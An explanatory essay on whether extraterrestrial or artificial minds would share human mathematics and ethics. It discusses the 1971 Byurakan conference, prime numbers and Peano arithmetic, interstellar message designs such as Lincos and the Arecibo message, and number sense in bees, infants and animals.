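# Would alien and artificial minds share human mathematics, and could ethics be as universal?

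## What would it mean for another mind to share our mathematics?

Many scientists expect mathematics to be universal, meaning that intelligent beings anywhere, however they evolved, would know the same mathematics that humans know. This matters to people who search for extraterrestrial civilizations or want to send them messages, because sender and recipient would share no language, body plan or history and would need something that both already understand. It also matters in philosophy, because if minds with nothing else in common would agree about numbers, we can ask why, and whether the same cause would lead them to agree about right and wrong.

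Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, stated the expectation plainly in September 1971, at a conference on communication with extraterrestrial intelligence in Soviet Armenia. According to NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Frank Drake and the physicist Philip Morrison organized the meeting with Soviet colleagues, and the American and Soviet academies of sciences jointly sponsored it during the Cold War. The agenda ranged from the search for signals and traces of engineering in space to the possible consequences of contact, according to Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory's *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. Most participants were natural scientists, but the organizers also invited two anthropologists and a historian, William H. McNeill of the University of Chicago.

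McNeill doubted that humans could make sense of an alien signal. Crick replied, "I think you do not allow for the existence of mathematics." He called mathematics a natural language that both parties would share and that a sender could easily put into a notation fit for transmission. McNeill was not persuaded, though most of the others sided with Crick. The philosopher Jennifer Whyte quotes the exchange from the proceedings in *Mathematical SETIbacks*.

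### Four senses of sharing

Crick's remark combines several claims, some of which can be true without the others. Whyte credits one distinction to the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin, who argued in 2001 that a theorem can be true everywhere and still be useless for communication if the recipients never formed its concepts. The distinction can be extended. Two minds may share mathematical truths but not concepts, concepts but not a choice of topics, or topics but not methods. Prime numbers illustrate all four kinds of sharing. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is evenly divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11.

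Of the four, truths are the most likely to be shared. Nobody on any planet can arrange 23 pebbles in two or more equal rows with more than one pebble in each, whatever they call the number. Wilson (2004), in *Mathematics for aliens*, recalls the film *Contact*, in which astronomers recognize an alien signal because it lists the primes, and asks how anyone could confirm that mathematics is the same throughout the universe. He wonders whether a star would look any different in a region where the order of multiplication mattered, and suspects that the question has no answer. But the question treats arithmetic as a hypothesis about stars. Mathematicians already use other kinds of multiplication in which order matters, for instance to describe rotations in space, and nobody takes these as evidence that 2 × 3 differs from 3 × 2. Similarly, when two raindrops merge into one, people conclude that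 addition is the wrong way to describe merging raindrops, not that 1 + 1 = 2 is false.

Concepts are less secure, and people have not always agreed on which numbers are prime. Euclid defined a prime number, in the standard English translation, as one "measured by an unit alone", which leaves open whether 1 is prime. Mathematicians now exclude it, and Whyte stresses that they did so for convenience. By the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. For example, 6 is 2 × 3. If 1 were prime, 6 would also be 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and every theorem that relies on unique factorization would need an extra clause. The modern definition was universally accepted only in the early twentieth century. Even after that, Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, suggested that an alien civilization might open with the primes and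 listed them as 1, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, which includes 1 and omits 2, perhaps by mistake.

Whyte explains such cases by open texture, a term that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. A concept has open texture if its content leaves some unforeseen case undecided, so that someone must choose how to extend it. She imagines a planet just like Earth, except that its early mathematicians were fascinated by twin primes and used the word "prime" only for these. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19. For these mathematicians 73 is prime, because 71 is its twin, but 23 is not, because 21 and 25 both have smaller factors. On another of her planets, people apply the word to many number systems, so whether 73 is prime depends on which factors one allows. If factors can involve i, the square root of −1, then 73 splits into (8 + 3i) × (8 − 3i),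 but 23 does not split.

The inhabitants of these planets use the word "prime" differently from humans and find different numbers remarkable, but they have made no mistakes and do not disagree with humans about any fact. A visitor could explain the human notion of a prime in five minutes. The difference causes confusion when the two sides cannot talk back and forth, as with a radio message that takes thousands of years to arrive.

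A mind could also have our concept of primes but no interest in it. Whyte mentions beings who evolved to perceive radio waves directly, as humans perceive light. They could receive a signal without building any equipment, and the senders would have to hope that they cared about number theory. For most of the time humans have studied primes, specialists did so for pleasure and found little practical use for them, so it is easy to picture competent engineers who never took them up.

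Two minds could study the same mathematics by different methods. *On Math, Matter and Mind* (Hut, Alford and Tegmark, 2005) presents the conflicting views of three physicists. One of them, Mark Alford, imagines "pragmatic aliens" who believe Fermat's last theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, because they computed millions of examples and found no exception. Human proofs do not impress them. They admit that a numerical search might have missed an exception, but they say human readers might equally have missed an error in a proof.

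The behavior of primes poses a problem for the aliens' reply. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that, for any number greater than 1, at least half of the numbers up to it have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, has three). The first exception is 906,150,257, so a search through the first nine hundred million numbers finds none. If Alford's aliens had relied on such a search, they would have taught their children a falsehood, so a difference in method can lead to disagreement about what is true. Rereading a proof can catch a slip in it, but repeating the same nine hundred million checks will never find a counterexample that lies beyond them.

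### Axioms, proofs and models

How do humans reach conclusions about every number without checking them all? They start from axioms, which are statements that they accept without proof, and derive the rest. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on) the standard list goes by the name of Peano arithmetic, after the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, who published an early version in 1889. In words:

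1. 0 is a number, and every number has exactly one next number.
2. 0 is not the next number after anything.
3. Different numbers have different next numbers.
4. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the next number after n to m gives the next number after m + n.
5. Multiplying a number by 0 gives 0, and multiplying m by the next number after n gives m × n, plus m.
6. If 0 has some property, and if whenever a number has the property the next number has it too, then every number has it.

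Mathematicians call the sixth item induction. Strictly, it is a family of axioms, one for each property expressible using 0, "next", addition and multiplication. Induction lets a finite argument cover infinitely many cases, which the pragmatic aliens try to do with millions of examples.

A proof is a finite list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 starts from the definition of 2 as the next number after 1. The fourth axiom makes 2 + 2 the next number after 2 + 1, and 2 + 1 the next number after 2 + 0, which is 2. So 2 + 1 is 3, and 2 + 2 is 4. Checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can do it.

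A model is a structure in which all the axioms come out true: a collection of things with a starting point, a "next" for each, and ways to add and multiply. The ordinary numbers are a model of Peano arithmetic. The hours on a clock are not, since 0 comes round again after 11, against the second axiom. Whatever one proves from the axioms holds in every model of them. (Some models contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number, which raises the question whether two minds that accept the same axioms must have the same numbers in view.)

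None of the six axioms is about primes. But a mind that accepts them, along with ordinary logic, is committed to accepting that 23 can't be factored into smaller numbers, and to every other provable fact about primes, even if it has no word for "prime" and doesn't want one.

Axioms also have limits. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent list of axioms that contains basic arithmetic and that a computer could print out, some statement about numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from the list. This applies to everybody's axioms alike, and two civilizations that worked from the same list would be unable to settle the same statements. So Freitas was wrong to infer from Gödel's result that alien mathematics must be at least somewhat at odds with ours.

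### The ladder of mathematics

How much agreement we should expect from another mind depends on which part of mathematics we mean. The parts form a rough ladder. At the bottom is a sense of rough quantity, the ability to see that one flock is larger than another without counting. Next is exact counting, which matches things one by one against a fixed sequence of words or marks and is needed to tell 23 from 24. Above that is arithmetic, with its sums, products and general laws, followed by geometry, the study of shape, and calculus, the study of continuous change. At the top is set theory, the general theory of collections, including infinite ones, in which mathematicians can define everything lower down.

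Agreement looks likelier on basic mathematics such as arithmetic, partly because almost any creature that gathers food or avoids rivals has some use for quantity. Disputes about arithmetic are also quick to settle, since two people who disagree about 23 × 73 can count out pebbles. More advanced mathematics involves choices that counting can't settle. Geometry once meant Euclid's geometry and now includes alternatives in which parallel lines behave differently. Whyte retells the philosopher Imre Lakatos's history of the word "polyhedron", a solid with flat faces. Mathematicians argued for about a century over what the word covers, including whether a picture frame with a hole in the middle counts. Calculus can be founded on limits or, as some logicians prefer, on infinitely small quantities. The standard axioms of set theory do not determine whether any infinite collection is larger than the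 whole numbers and smaller than the points on a line, and mathematicians could add an axiom either way without contradiction (provided that the standard ones are consistent). Two civilizations could make different choices there without either being wrong.

The rungs follow the human order, and only loosely. Whyte's lovers of twin primes had an advanced theory of numbers before their geometry had developed far. Another mind may also neglect mathematics on a low rung. At the 1971 conference, the Soviet radio astronomer Lev Gindilis argued that sender and recipient already share the stretch of space between their antennas, whose physics limits what both can build. Anyone who builds a radio telescope presumably knows some geometry and some equivalent of calculus. Primes are simpler than either, but an antenna designer can manage without them.

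### What the philosophers would predict

Philosophers of mathematics disagree about what numbers are, and their positions lead to different predictions about other minds. Platonists hold that mathematical objects exist independently of anyone's thoughts, so they expect all who study them to find the same facts. Formalists see mathematics as working out the consequences of stated rules. They would expect aliens who adopted our rules to get our theorems, but have no particular reason to expect aliens to adopt those rules. Constructivists hold that a mathematical statement is true only if someone can prove it by an explicit construction. They would expect agreement on calculations but possible disagreement about infinite collections, where most human mathematicians accept that a thing exists without being able to produce an example. Others, including the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist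 Rafael Núñez, trace mathematics to the human body and brain, which implies that minds with very different bodies would probably have different mathematical concepts.

Working scientists mix these positions. Max Tegmark, another of the three physicists, defines mathematics as the study of formal systems, as a formalist would, but describes his overall picture as a radical Platonism. He compares mathematical structures to a city that exists before anyone explores it. He grants that fashion and prejudice may keep a civilization out of the side streets, but he argues that any civilization that starts exploring will find the main squares, so mathematics is the same for humans, computers and extraterrestrials.

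Alford thinks that this shows less than it seems to. Humans would decide which alien activities to call mathematics, and if they picked the ones that resembled their own, agreement would be guaranteed. He has a point, though one could choose the test in advance, such as whether anything the aliens do obeys the six axioms above. Alford adds that the aliens might fail any such test and still be good engineers, using rules of thumb where humans have theories. He also observes that a perfect match with every alien we met would not refute the view that minds make mathematics, since the minds might just be alike. Contact could therefore reveal a good deal about shared concepts and topics without helping to settle the dispute between Platonists and their opponents.

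### The same questions about ethics

All four senses apply to morality. Take the claim that it is wrong to break a promise merely because keeping it has become inconvenient. One can ask whether this is true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, as moral realists believe some moral claims are. One can also ask whether another species would have the concept of a promise, since creatures who could not hide their intentions might never need it. Their moral topics could differ too. A species that laid thousands of eggs and left them might never wonder what parents owe their children. Some humans argue from general principles, but another species might settle every case by precedent or by asking the oldest member present.

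Some people take the solid, "out there" feel of a correct sum as a sign that numbers do not depend on minds. Alford replies that the grammar of one's native language feels just as solid, and so does a core of plainly right and plainly wrong actions. If he is right, the feeling is weak evidence that either arithmetic or ethics is independent of minds, and anyone who claims that either one holds for all minds needs another argument.

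Ethics also has a difficulty with no close counterpart in arithmetic. Someone who learns that cruelty is wrong is supposed to stop being cruel, whereas learning that 23 is prime calls for no change in behavior. Philosophers disagree about how closely moral judgment is tied to motivation. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some pull against doing it. Externalists think a person can sincerely make that judgment and feel no pull at all. If the externalists are right, an alien civilization could accept every moral truth that humans accept, defend it with the same arguments, and still treat us abominably.

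## How do messages to extraterrestrials rely on mathematics, and would they be understood?

By the time Crick told the 1971 conference that mathematics is easy to put into a form fit for transmission, two designers had already tried to show how. One was Lancelot Hogben, a British zoologist and popular writer on mathematics, who presented a radio code he named Astraglossa in a 1952 lecture to the British Interplanetary Society. Hogben expected any beings who organize settled life around the seasons to have the abstract concept of number, so he proposed to begin with arithmetic and go on to astronomy. According to CosmicOS's *Astraglossa* (2014), a summary of the lecture, his first transmission would have been 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, with a run of pulses for each number and distinctive flashes for "plus" and "equals". Later he would send false sums with a mark of denial, and sums with a number missing,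 to establish a way of asking questions. Researchers now call such work METI, for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence.

### Lincos, from pulses to promises

The other designer was Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician at Utrecht, who published a much fuller scheme in 1960. He called it Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, or "cosmic language". Freudenthal assumed that the recipients already knew mathematics and wanted to use it to teach them a language. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026) points out that a schoolteacher has the opposite task, because pupils know the language but not the mathematics.

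Nobody can point at an object over the radio, so Freudenthal looked for signals that show what they mean. Numbers are the easiest, since four pulses are an example of four things. Pauses work similarly, with a longer pause marking a stronger break. Most other words in Lincos are arbitrary signals whose meaning the recipients must work out from examples. The message opens with comparisons, such as five pulses, an unknown signal and three pulses, and repeats the pattern with many numbers.

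An invented sample shows how the recipients would reason. Suppose they receive 5 ZUB 3, 7 ZUB 2 and 9 ZUB 4, where the digits stand for runs of pulses and ZUB for an unfamiliar signal. ZUB could mean "is greater than". It could also mean "differs from", or "has no common factor with", since no whole number above 1 divides both members of any of these pairs. A fourth transmission, 6 ZUB 2, eliminates the idea about common factors, because 2 divides both numbers. "Differs from" survives, and no further example of this kind can eliminate it, because a larger number always differs from a smaller one. The recipients have to notice that the larger number came first every time and assume that the sender would have included 3 ZUB 5 if it were correct. Freudenthal helps them by using another signal for "less than", with the smaller number first. Even so, they are guessing at how a cooperative teacher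 chooses examples. (Philosophers dispute whether any finite list of examples could fix a meaning, even between two humans.)

*Towards a Cosmic Language* (Freudenthal, 1980) shows how recipients could misread a simple arithmetic lesson. Suppose a message begins with the sums 4 POF 2 RIK 6 and 2 POF 1 RIK 3, where POF is meant as "plus" and RIK as "equals". Recipients could just as well read POF as "equals" and RIK as "subtracted from", since 4 equals 2 subtracted from 6, and 2 equals 1 subtracted from 3. To avoid this, Freudenthal would never send more than one doubtful word at a time. He would first establish RIK with examples like 4 RIK 4 and only then use it in sums. Hogben's opening sum also has two unknown signals, but it happens to rule out this misreading because it repeats "plus", so 1 would have to equal 2.

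After the basic operations, Freudenthal replaces runs of pulses with binary numerals and then introduces variables. *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, Bassi's 1992 survey of the book, reproduces the lesson on variables. The recipients see that 4 + 3 > 2 + 3, that 4 + 13 > 2 + 13 and that 4 + 1 > 2 + 1, and finally 4 + a > 2 + a, from which they should gather that "a" stands for any number. Freudenthal teaches "implies" by placing a new signal between pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first. He presents prime numbers by listing numbers that are prime and others that are not. Bassi notes that he deliberately sends no formal definition of the natural numbers, such as the Peano axioms.

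Freudenthal then teaches the recipients about time. They hear an unknown word, one long pulse, the sign for "equals", another unknown word and a numeral. He repeats this with pulses of other lengths and on other wavelengths until they notice that the numeral is always proportional to the length of the pulse. They can then conclude that the first word means "duration" and the second is a unit of time, and they know exactly how long the unit is because they have just received several samples of it. From then on a clock ticks in the background, which lets Freudenthal refer to past events. He sends a noise, followed by the clock readings before and after it, a new word meaning "happened" and a copy of the noise.

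Freudenthal's chapter on behavior resembles a radio play, with characters who can only talk and who at first discuss only mathematics. One asks another for the x that satisfies 4x = 10. The second answers 10/4, and the first replies *Mal*. The answer 1/4 also gets *Mal*, but 5/2 gets *Ben*. The recipients should infer that *Ben* expresses approval and *Mal* disapproval. They should also see that neither word means "true" or "false", since 10/4 is correct but the questioner rejects it for not being in lowest terms. An attentive recipient could reach other conclusions, for instance that *Ben* means "finished", because it comes last. Freudenthal relies on many further scenes to exclude such readings. Later scenes introduce knowing, wishing and being polite, and two characters promise each other something, after which a third states that they are obliged to do it.

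A fourth chapter covers space, motion and mass. Freudenthal announced a second volume, on matter, the Earth and life, but it seems never to have appeared. According to Bassi, the scheme's audience must be able to receive radio signals and measure their duration and frequency, have arithmetical intuitions somewhat like ours, and have a language that handles context and implication much as human languages do.

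### Messages that form pictures

Frank Drake and his colleagues at the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a picture. On 16 November 1974 (Palencia-Torres, Quiñones-Martínez and colleagues, 2024, *The Last Arecibo Message*), they transmitted 1,679 binary digits, alternating between two frequencies. The digits form the picture if the recipients arrange them in rows. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, only two rectangles with more than one row and more than one column are possible. A message of 1,680 digits would have allowed 38. In 23 rows of 73, the digits look like a jumble. In 73 rows of 23, they show the numbers from one to ten, the atomic numbers of five chemical elements, the double helix of DNA, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope itself.

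If interference turns a 1 into a 0, only one square of the picture changes color. But if the recipients miss a digit, every digit after it shifts by one place. They would also have 1,678 digits, which is the product of the primes 2 and 839, so following the prime rule would lead them to lay out a strip two squares wide. Carl Sagan recognized the danger of lost digits, Whyte reports, and repeating the message would overcome it.

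Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas later used a different format in the pages they wrote for the Cosmic Call transmissions, which a planetary radar at Evpatoria sent in 1999 and 2003. Each page is a square of 127 by 127 digits. Because 127 is prime, the digits fit no other rectangle, so recipients do not have to choose between two layouts. The pages begin with numerals and arithmetic and move on to physical subjects such as the hydrogen atom. Whyte notes that Dutil and Dumas picked primes largely for aesthetic reasons and also included synchronization marks, which let recipients find the layout without number theory.

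Beacon in the Galaxy, a 2022 message design by Jonathan Jiang and colleagues, relies more on primes. It includes a list of primes and a representation of the largest one then known, 2^82,589,933 − 1. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that no known natural process generates the primes, so a list of them would reveal intelligence. Whyte replies that this works only if the recipients recognize the list.

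CosmicOS, by Paul Fitzpatrick of MIT, makes Lincos more like a programming language. Its alphabet has four symbols, for 0, 1 and an opening and closing bracket, and the recipients are supposed to run the message on a computer. They can vary an expression and see what results, which partly makes up for having to wait centuries for an answer from Earth. But they must understand the rules far more exactly than someone looking at a picture. The mathematician Carl DeVito and the linguist Richard Oehrle proposed a language with a grammar like that of Lincos, whose vocabulary refers to physical and chemical facts. Chemists on any planet will meet the same elements, but a message about them still needs arithmetic, starting with counting, because elements are distinguished by the number of protons in the nucleus.

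### What happened when people tried to read them

In 1962, long before the Arecibo transmission, Drake tested an early version of his message by sending it to the nine other participants of a conference held the year before at Green Bank, West Virginia. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) reports that only Bernard Oliver, an engineer, answered. His reply was a string of digits that, laid out properly, showed an olive in a martini glass. He had grasped that the message was a picture, but his reply did not show whether he had understood what was in it. Drake also sent the message to several Nobel laureates, and according to BBC Science Focus' *Alien contact*, none of them deciphered it correctly. One physicist took the digits for a close approximation to the quantum numbers of the electrons in an iron atom. After Drake submitted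 the message to a magazine for amateur codebreakers, an electrical engineer in Brooklyn deciphered most of it.

The physicist's mistake should worry message designers more than the failures do, because he knew plenty of mathematics and used it to find a pattern that nobody had put there.

Busch and Reddick (2009), in *Testing SETI Message Designs*, ran a more careful test of the approach that Freudenthal favored. Michael Busch wrote a message of about 75 kilobits, with no pictures, and gave Rachel Reddick a copy missing the first 10% to 20% and about 2% of the rest. She worked mostly with pencil, paper and a text editor's search-and-replace function. She noticed that two strings occurred far more often than any others, and in almost equal numbers, and guessed correctly that they were opening and closing brackets. Inside the brackets, some statements had the same number on both sides of one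 sign, and others had different numbers on either side of another, so she read the signs as "equals" and "does not equal". She then worked out addition, multiplication and powers. After about twelve hours she had read most of the message, including a description of the Sun and its planets.

Reddick found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest. Busch had defined his units through quantities such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, which is about 1,836 in any units. Reddick later saved time by recognizing the chemical formulas for hydrogen, oxygen and water, a shortcut Busch had not planned. She also already knew the composition of the Sun, and Busch had warned her that the message was not a picture. Five undergraduates tried the same text for at most an hour each. Three identified the brackets, and two of these also worked out the signs for equality and the notation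 for whole numbers.

The text that Busch and Reddick published contains an error. It gives the constant *e* as 2.78183 instead of about 2.71828, but it correctly gives the square of *e* as 7.38906. Recipients could therefore find the mistake by multiplication, without help from the sender. Few kinds of message allow this, which is a good reason to begin with mathematics.

In a larger test, René Heller, an astronomer in Germany, posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook on 26 April 2016 and invited anyone to decode them. The total equals 7 × 359 × 757, and the digits form seven pages, each 359 squares wide and 757 high. The first page shows a frame marking the page size, the second counts from 0 to 756, the third lists the first 757 primes, and the last four contain images. Each image has two very large numbers at the top, one for a length and one for a time. Solvers had to work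 out that these were in units built from the speed of light, the strength of gravity and Planck's constant. Heller asked them six questions, including how tall the aliens were (2.45 meters) and how long they lived (180 years).

The first solutions reached Heller the next day. By the deadline on 3 June he had 66 correct ones from 71 people, some of whom had worked in teams. Most submissions were wrong at first, but most were right after 7 May, by which time newspapers had covered the challenge and someone had posted a spoiler on Reddit. Heller estimates that only about half of the correct solutions were fully independent. He received more than 300 replies, but these include comments and requests for hints, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Of the successful solvers, 31% had a bachelor's degree and 20% a doctorate, mostly in the natural sciences, and two were still at junior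 school.

In May 2023 the artist Daniela de Paulis staged a closer imitation of receiving an alien message, called A Sign in Space. A European spacecraft orbiting Mars beamed an encoded message to Earth, radio telescopes recorded it, and volunteers around the world worked on the recordings online. About a year later an American father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, turned the data into a picture of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but this did not settle what the picture was meant to convey. *Beyond the Beacon* (2026), a paper on how states and companies might compete over a detected signal, warns that a genuine message may have more than one coherent interpretation and that people may mistake a confident wrong decoding for the right one.

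All these solvers were human, and most had a scientific education like the sender's. Heller concedes that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, because no two technological civilizations here developed their astronomy independently. Some researchers have suggested honeybees as a stand-in for a more foreign mind. The tests show that people can work out the arithmetic in an unknown notation without help, but have more trouble with the material that follows.

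### Would the recipients have the right mathematics?

In *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, De Bruin (2001) doubts that the recipients would get even that far. He bases his distinction between true and shared mathematics on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein thought that people keep a calculation because it suits their lives, even though no observation could make them call it false. He imagined timber sellers who priced a pile by the area of ground it covered, regardless of its height. People who traded like that might have little use for our way of calculating volume.

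De Bruin's other argument is about keys, the parts of a message that explain how to read the rest. The recipients would have to know that the key is an explanation, and before that, that the signal is a message at all. If they need a second key to know this, they need a third to read the second, and so on without end. The decoding tests suggest an answer, at least for arithmetic. Reddick had no key, but she could tell that a guess was good because it turned hundreds of statements into true equations. Swapping the signs for "equals" and "does not equal" would have made nearly all of them false. But this check works only for recipients who already know the sums and who expect a stranger to send true ones. De Bruin concludes that the search is not hopeless, but that it can succeed only with beings who resemble us.

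Whyte goes further, arguing that even close resemblance might not be enough for messages of the Arecibo type. Her two planets, where the word "prime" applies to different numbers than it does here, both lie in the direction of the Arecibo transmission. On the first, mathematicians proved a famous theorem about twin primes before they had a general concept of primes. They later noticed unpaired numbers such as 23, which share some properties of the twins, and voted not to count them as primes. For the radio astronomers there, 1,679 is therefore not a product of two primes. They could still factor it, but nothing would prompt them to, and they have limited time for what may be noise.

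On the second planet, mathematicians began studying abstract number systems early and used the same word for primes in all of them. They would immediately see that 23 and 73 divide 1,679, and they would also see its further factors in other number systems. They would find this about as exciting as noticing that "carthorse" is an anagram of "orchestra".

Whyte argues that even if the modern definition of a prime leaves nothing open, the concept only needs to have been open in the past, since another civilization could have settled it differently before making its own definition precise. Senders could also reply that these planets are places where the message fails, like planets without radio. Whyte calls this a retreat from the purpose of messaging, and adds that we have no principled reason to think our notion of a prime exists anywhere but here. She claims only that her planets are possible,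 not that they are likely.

The first planet looks rather unlikely. Its inhabitants recognize only twin primes, which exclude 2 because neither 0 nor 4 is prime, so they cannot break any even number down into the primes they recognize. Anyone there who studied factors would constantly need the rejected numbers and would probably have a name for them. Whyte may also overrate how striking 1,679 is to humans, who are convinced by the picture instead. Among the first thousand whole numbers, 299 are products of two primes, as 1,679 is, so a message of random length would quite often have the same property.

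A recipient can find the picture without using primes by trying one row width after another. Reddick did roughly this with a Cosmic Call message, widening and narrowing her text editor's window until the image appeared, and she found it trivial. Software can also search for the layout. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) describes a score for structure that picks out the correct layout of the Arecibo message without any information about familiar shapes. *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods* (2026) reports a less clear result for another measure, tested on every width from 10 to 100. The raw score favored a width of 11, and the correct width of 23 won only after the researchers corrected for the shape of the grid, a step they examined after an exploratory scan. So the method works on a message whose layout is already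 known, but may need a lucky choice when the layout is unknown. It also assumes that recipients would think to arrange a signal in rows, which beings without anything like sight might never do.

Jill Tarter, a longtime leader of the SETI Institute, defines intelligence for the search as the ability to build a transmitter, because that is what astronomers can detect. Gindilis, who stressed the physics that both sides share, compared contact to a game in which the players want each other to succeed but cannot confer. Each must guess the other's strategy, and physics helps by making some wavelengths better than others. Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, concludes that senders can ignore most imaginable aliens and design messages for those who build radio or laser equipment. He also cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who expected every intelligence to discover certain very simple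 ideas, including arithmetic.

Building a sensitive radio telescope requires measurement, ratios and some geometry, but it does not require prime numbers, with one possible exception. The builders must measure lengths accurately to keep the dish's shape to within a fraction of a wavelength, compare frequencies, and follow a source across the sky as their planet turns. The possible exception is the fast Fourier transform, a method of calculation that human astronomers use to search for narrow signals. It runs fastest when the number of samples has many small factors, so engineers who used it would have a practical reason to care how a number divides. They would not have that reason if they sorted frequencies with banks of tuned circuits instead.

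Lincos does better by this standard than the Arecibo message, at least in its early chapters. To learn Freudenthal's unit of time, the recipients need only notice that a number grows in proportion to the length of a pulse, and anyone who can build a receiver must already be good at measuring pulses. The later chapters depend on recipients who correct one another's sums and would recognize *Mal* as a rebuke, and a working antenna is not evidence of either.

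## Does number sense in animals and infants show that evolved minds arrive at arithmetic?

Honeybees are probably the animals least like us that anyone has taught to do something like a sum. Scarlett Howard, a biologist at Monash University in Australia, and her colleagues argued in the journal *Leonardo* that bees can therefore stand in for extraterrestrials, and news sites reported the idea widely in January 2026. According to Monash Lens' *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life*, the ancestors of bees and humans separated more than 600 million years ago, and their brains differ greatly in size and structure, yet both species communicate, live in complex societies and have some mathematical ability. If two species so different can do mathematics, the argument goes, then mathematics may be a consequence of intelligence and not a human construction. Universe Today's *Could Bees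 Be a Model for SETI Searches?* reports that the bees identify Arabic and Roman numerals, but Howard's bees had only learned to match characters with small quantities.

Whether the argument works depends on what bees, babies and other animals actually do with quantities, and on how close this comes to arithmetic.

### Exact up to four, rough beyond

Number sense is the ability to judge roughly how many things there are without counting words. Psychologists usually divide it into two systems. The object tracking system keeps a separate entry in memory for each thing it follows, which makes it exact but limits it to about four things. People use it to see at a glance that there are three coins on a table. The approximate number system handles larger groups and has no upper limit, but its accuracy in comparing two numbers depends on their ratio, not their difference. This pattern is called Weber's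 law, after the physiologist Ernst Weber, who found it in how people compare weights.

Suppose that an animal's estimates scatter around the true number in a bell curve, with a typical error of 20%. If it sees 8 dots and 16 dots, it will pick the larger group about 99% of the time. With 16 and 32, its errors are twice as large, but so is the gap, so its success rate stays the same. If the gap stays at 8, the task gets harder as the numbers grow. The animal is right about 92% of the time with 16 and 24, and 84% of the time with 24 and 32. With 23 and 24, it is right about 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

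Real animals roughly fit this picture. Bán, Lőrincz and colleagues (2026), in *PriMath*, offered 14 untrained marmosets and tamarins in a Hungarian zoo a choice between two groups of grape pieces. The monkeys chose the larger group 62% of the time with 1 against 2, 58% with 6 against 12, and 79% with 1 against 4. They did no better than chance with 3 against 4 or 6 against 8. Difficulty followed the ratio, as Weber's law predicts, but a system that tracks up to four things exactly should have made 3 against 4 easy. Zanon, Brennan and colleagues (2026) cite other cases in which small numbers follow Weber's law in their review *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense*, so the border at four may be less sharp than usually thought.

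The grape pieces were also all the same size, so the monkeys may have wanted more grape and ignored the number of pieces. The same problem comes up throughout this research.

### Do infants add?

In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn reported that infants of four and five months can do simple sums. A baby watched a Mickey Mouse doll on a small stage. A screen rose to hide the doll, a hand put a second doll behind the screen, and the screen dropped to show either two dolls or, by means of a trapdoor, only one. The babies looked longer at the impossible result, which psychologists usually take as a sign of surprise. They also looked longer when 1 + 1 appeared to make 3 and when 2 − 1 appeared to leave 2. Wynn concluded that infants calculate exact answers. *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* calls her results robust but says they have caused theoretical debate.

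Not every laboratory obtained the same result. In 2017 the psychologists Joan Christodoulou, Andrew Lac and David Moore combined 26 samples, with 550 infants in all, and found that on average the babies looked longer at the wrong outcomes, by about a third of a standard deviation. They suspected that successful experiments had been more likely to be published, but thought the effect would survive a correction for this.

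So the effect is probably real, but it may not be addition. A baby who remembers each doll separately will notice if one has vanished or an extra one has turned up, much as someone can notice, without subtracting, that a guest has left the room. To rule this out, experimenters need numbers too large to track. Koleen McCrink and Wynn ran one such test on *operational momentum*, a tendency to overshoot when adding and undershoot when subtracting. *Examining the Presence and Determinants of Operational Momentum in Childhood* reports that they showed nine-month-olds sequences such as 6 + 4 with an outcome of 5, 10 or 20, and that the infants looked longer at 5 but not at 20. The infants seem to have expected adding to make a group bigger, but to have had only a loose idea of how much bigger.

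### Animals and their neurons

Wild animals use quantity in many ways. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* (Macchinizzi, Felisatti and Rugani, 2025) describes lionesses that were less willing to approach the recorded roars of three strangers than those of one. American coots keep track of how many eggs they have laid and reject extra ones that other birds add. Mosquitofish, which are safer in larger shoals, can tell 4 fish from 8 but not 4 from 6.

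Some animals also follow changes in a group that they can't see. In one experiment, newborn chicks grew up with five objects, which they treated as companions. The objects disappeared one by one behind two screens, and some moved from one screen to the other. The chicks could compare the hidden groups even when one screen hid 1 + 2 objects and the other 4 − 2. Researchers take care not to give the answer away in such tests because of a horse called Clever Hans. In the early 1900s, Hans appeared to answer sums by tapping his hoof, but he was watching for signs that his questioner unconsciously gave when the taps reached the right number.

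Recordings from brains avoid some of these difficulties. *Is 'number sense' a sense?* (Matsushima, 2025) summarizes findings of number neurons in rhesus monkeys, crows and young chicks. The crows had never been trained with numbers. A neuron tuned to three fires most when the animal sees three things, less for two or four, and still less for one or five. Since neighboring numbers excite many of the same neurons, an animal with such a brain would confuse 4 with 5 more often than with 8. Matsushima doubts that "sense" is the right word, because no organ detects number the way eyes detect light, and suggests that the neurons may be part of how an animal selects an action.

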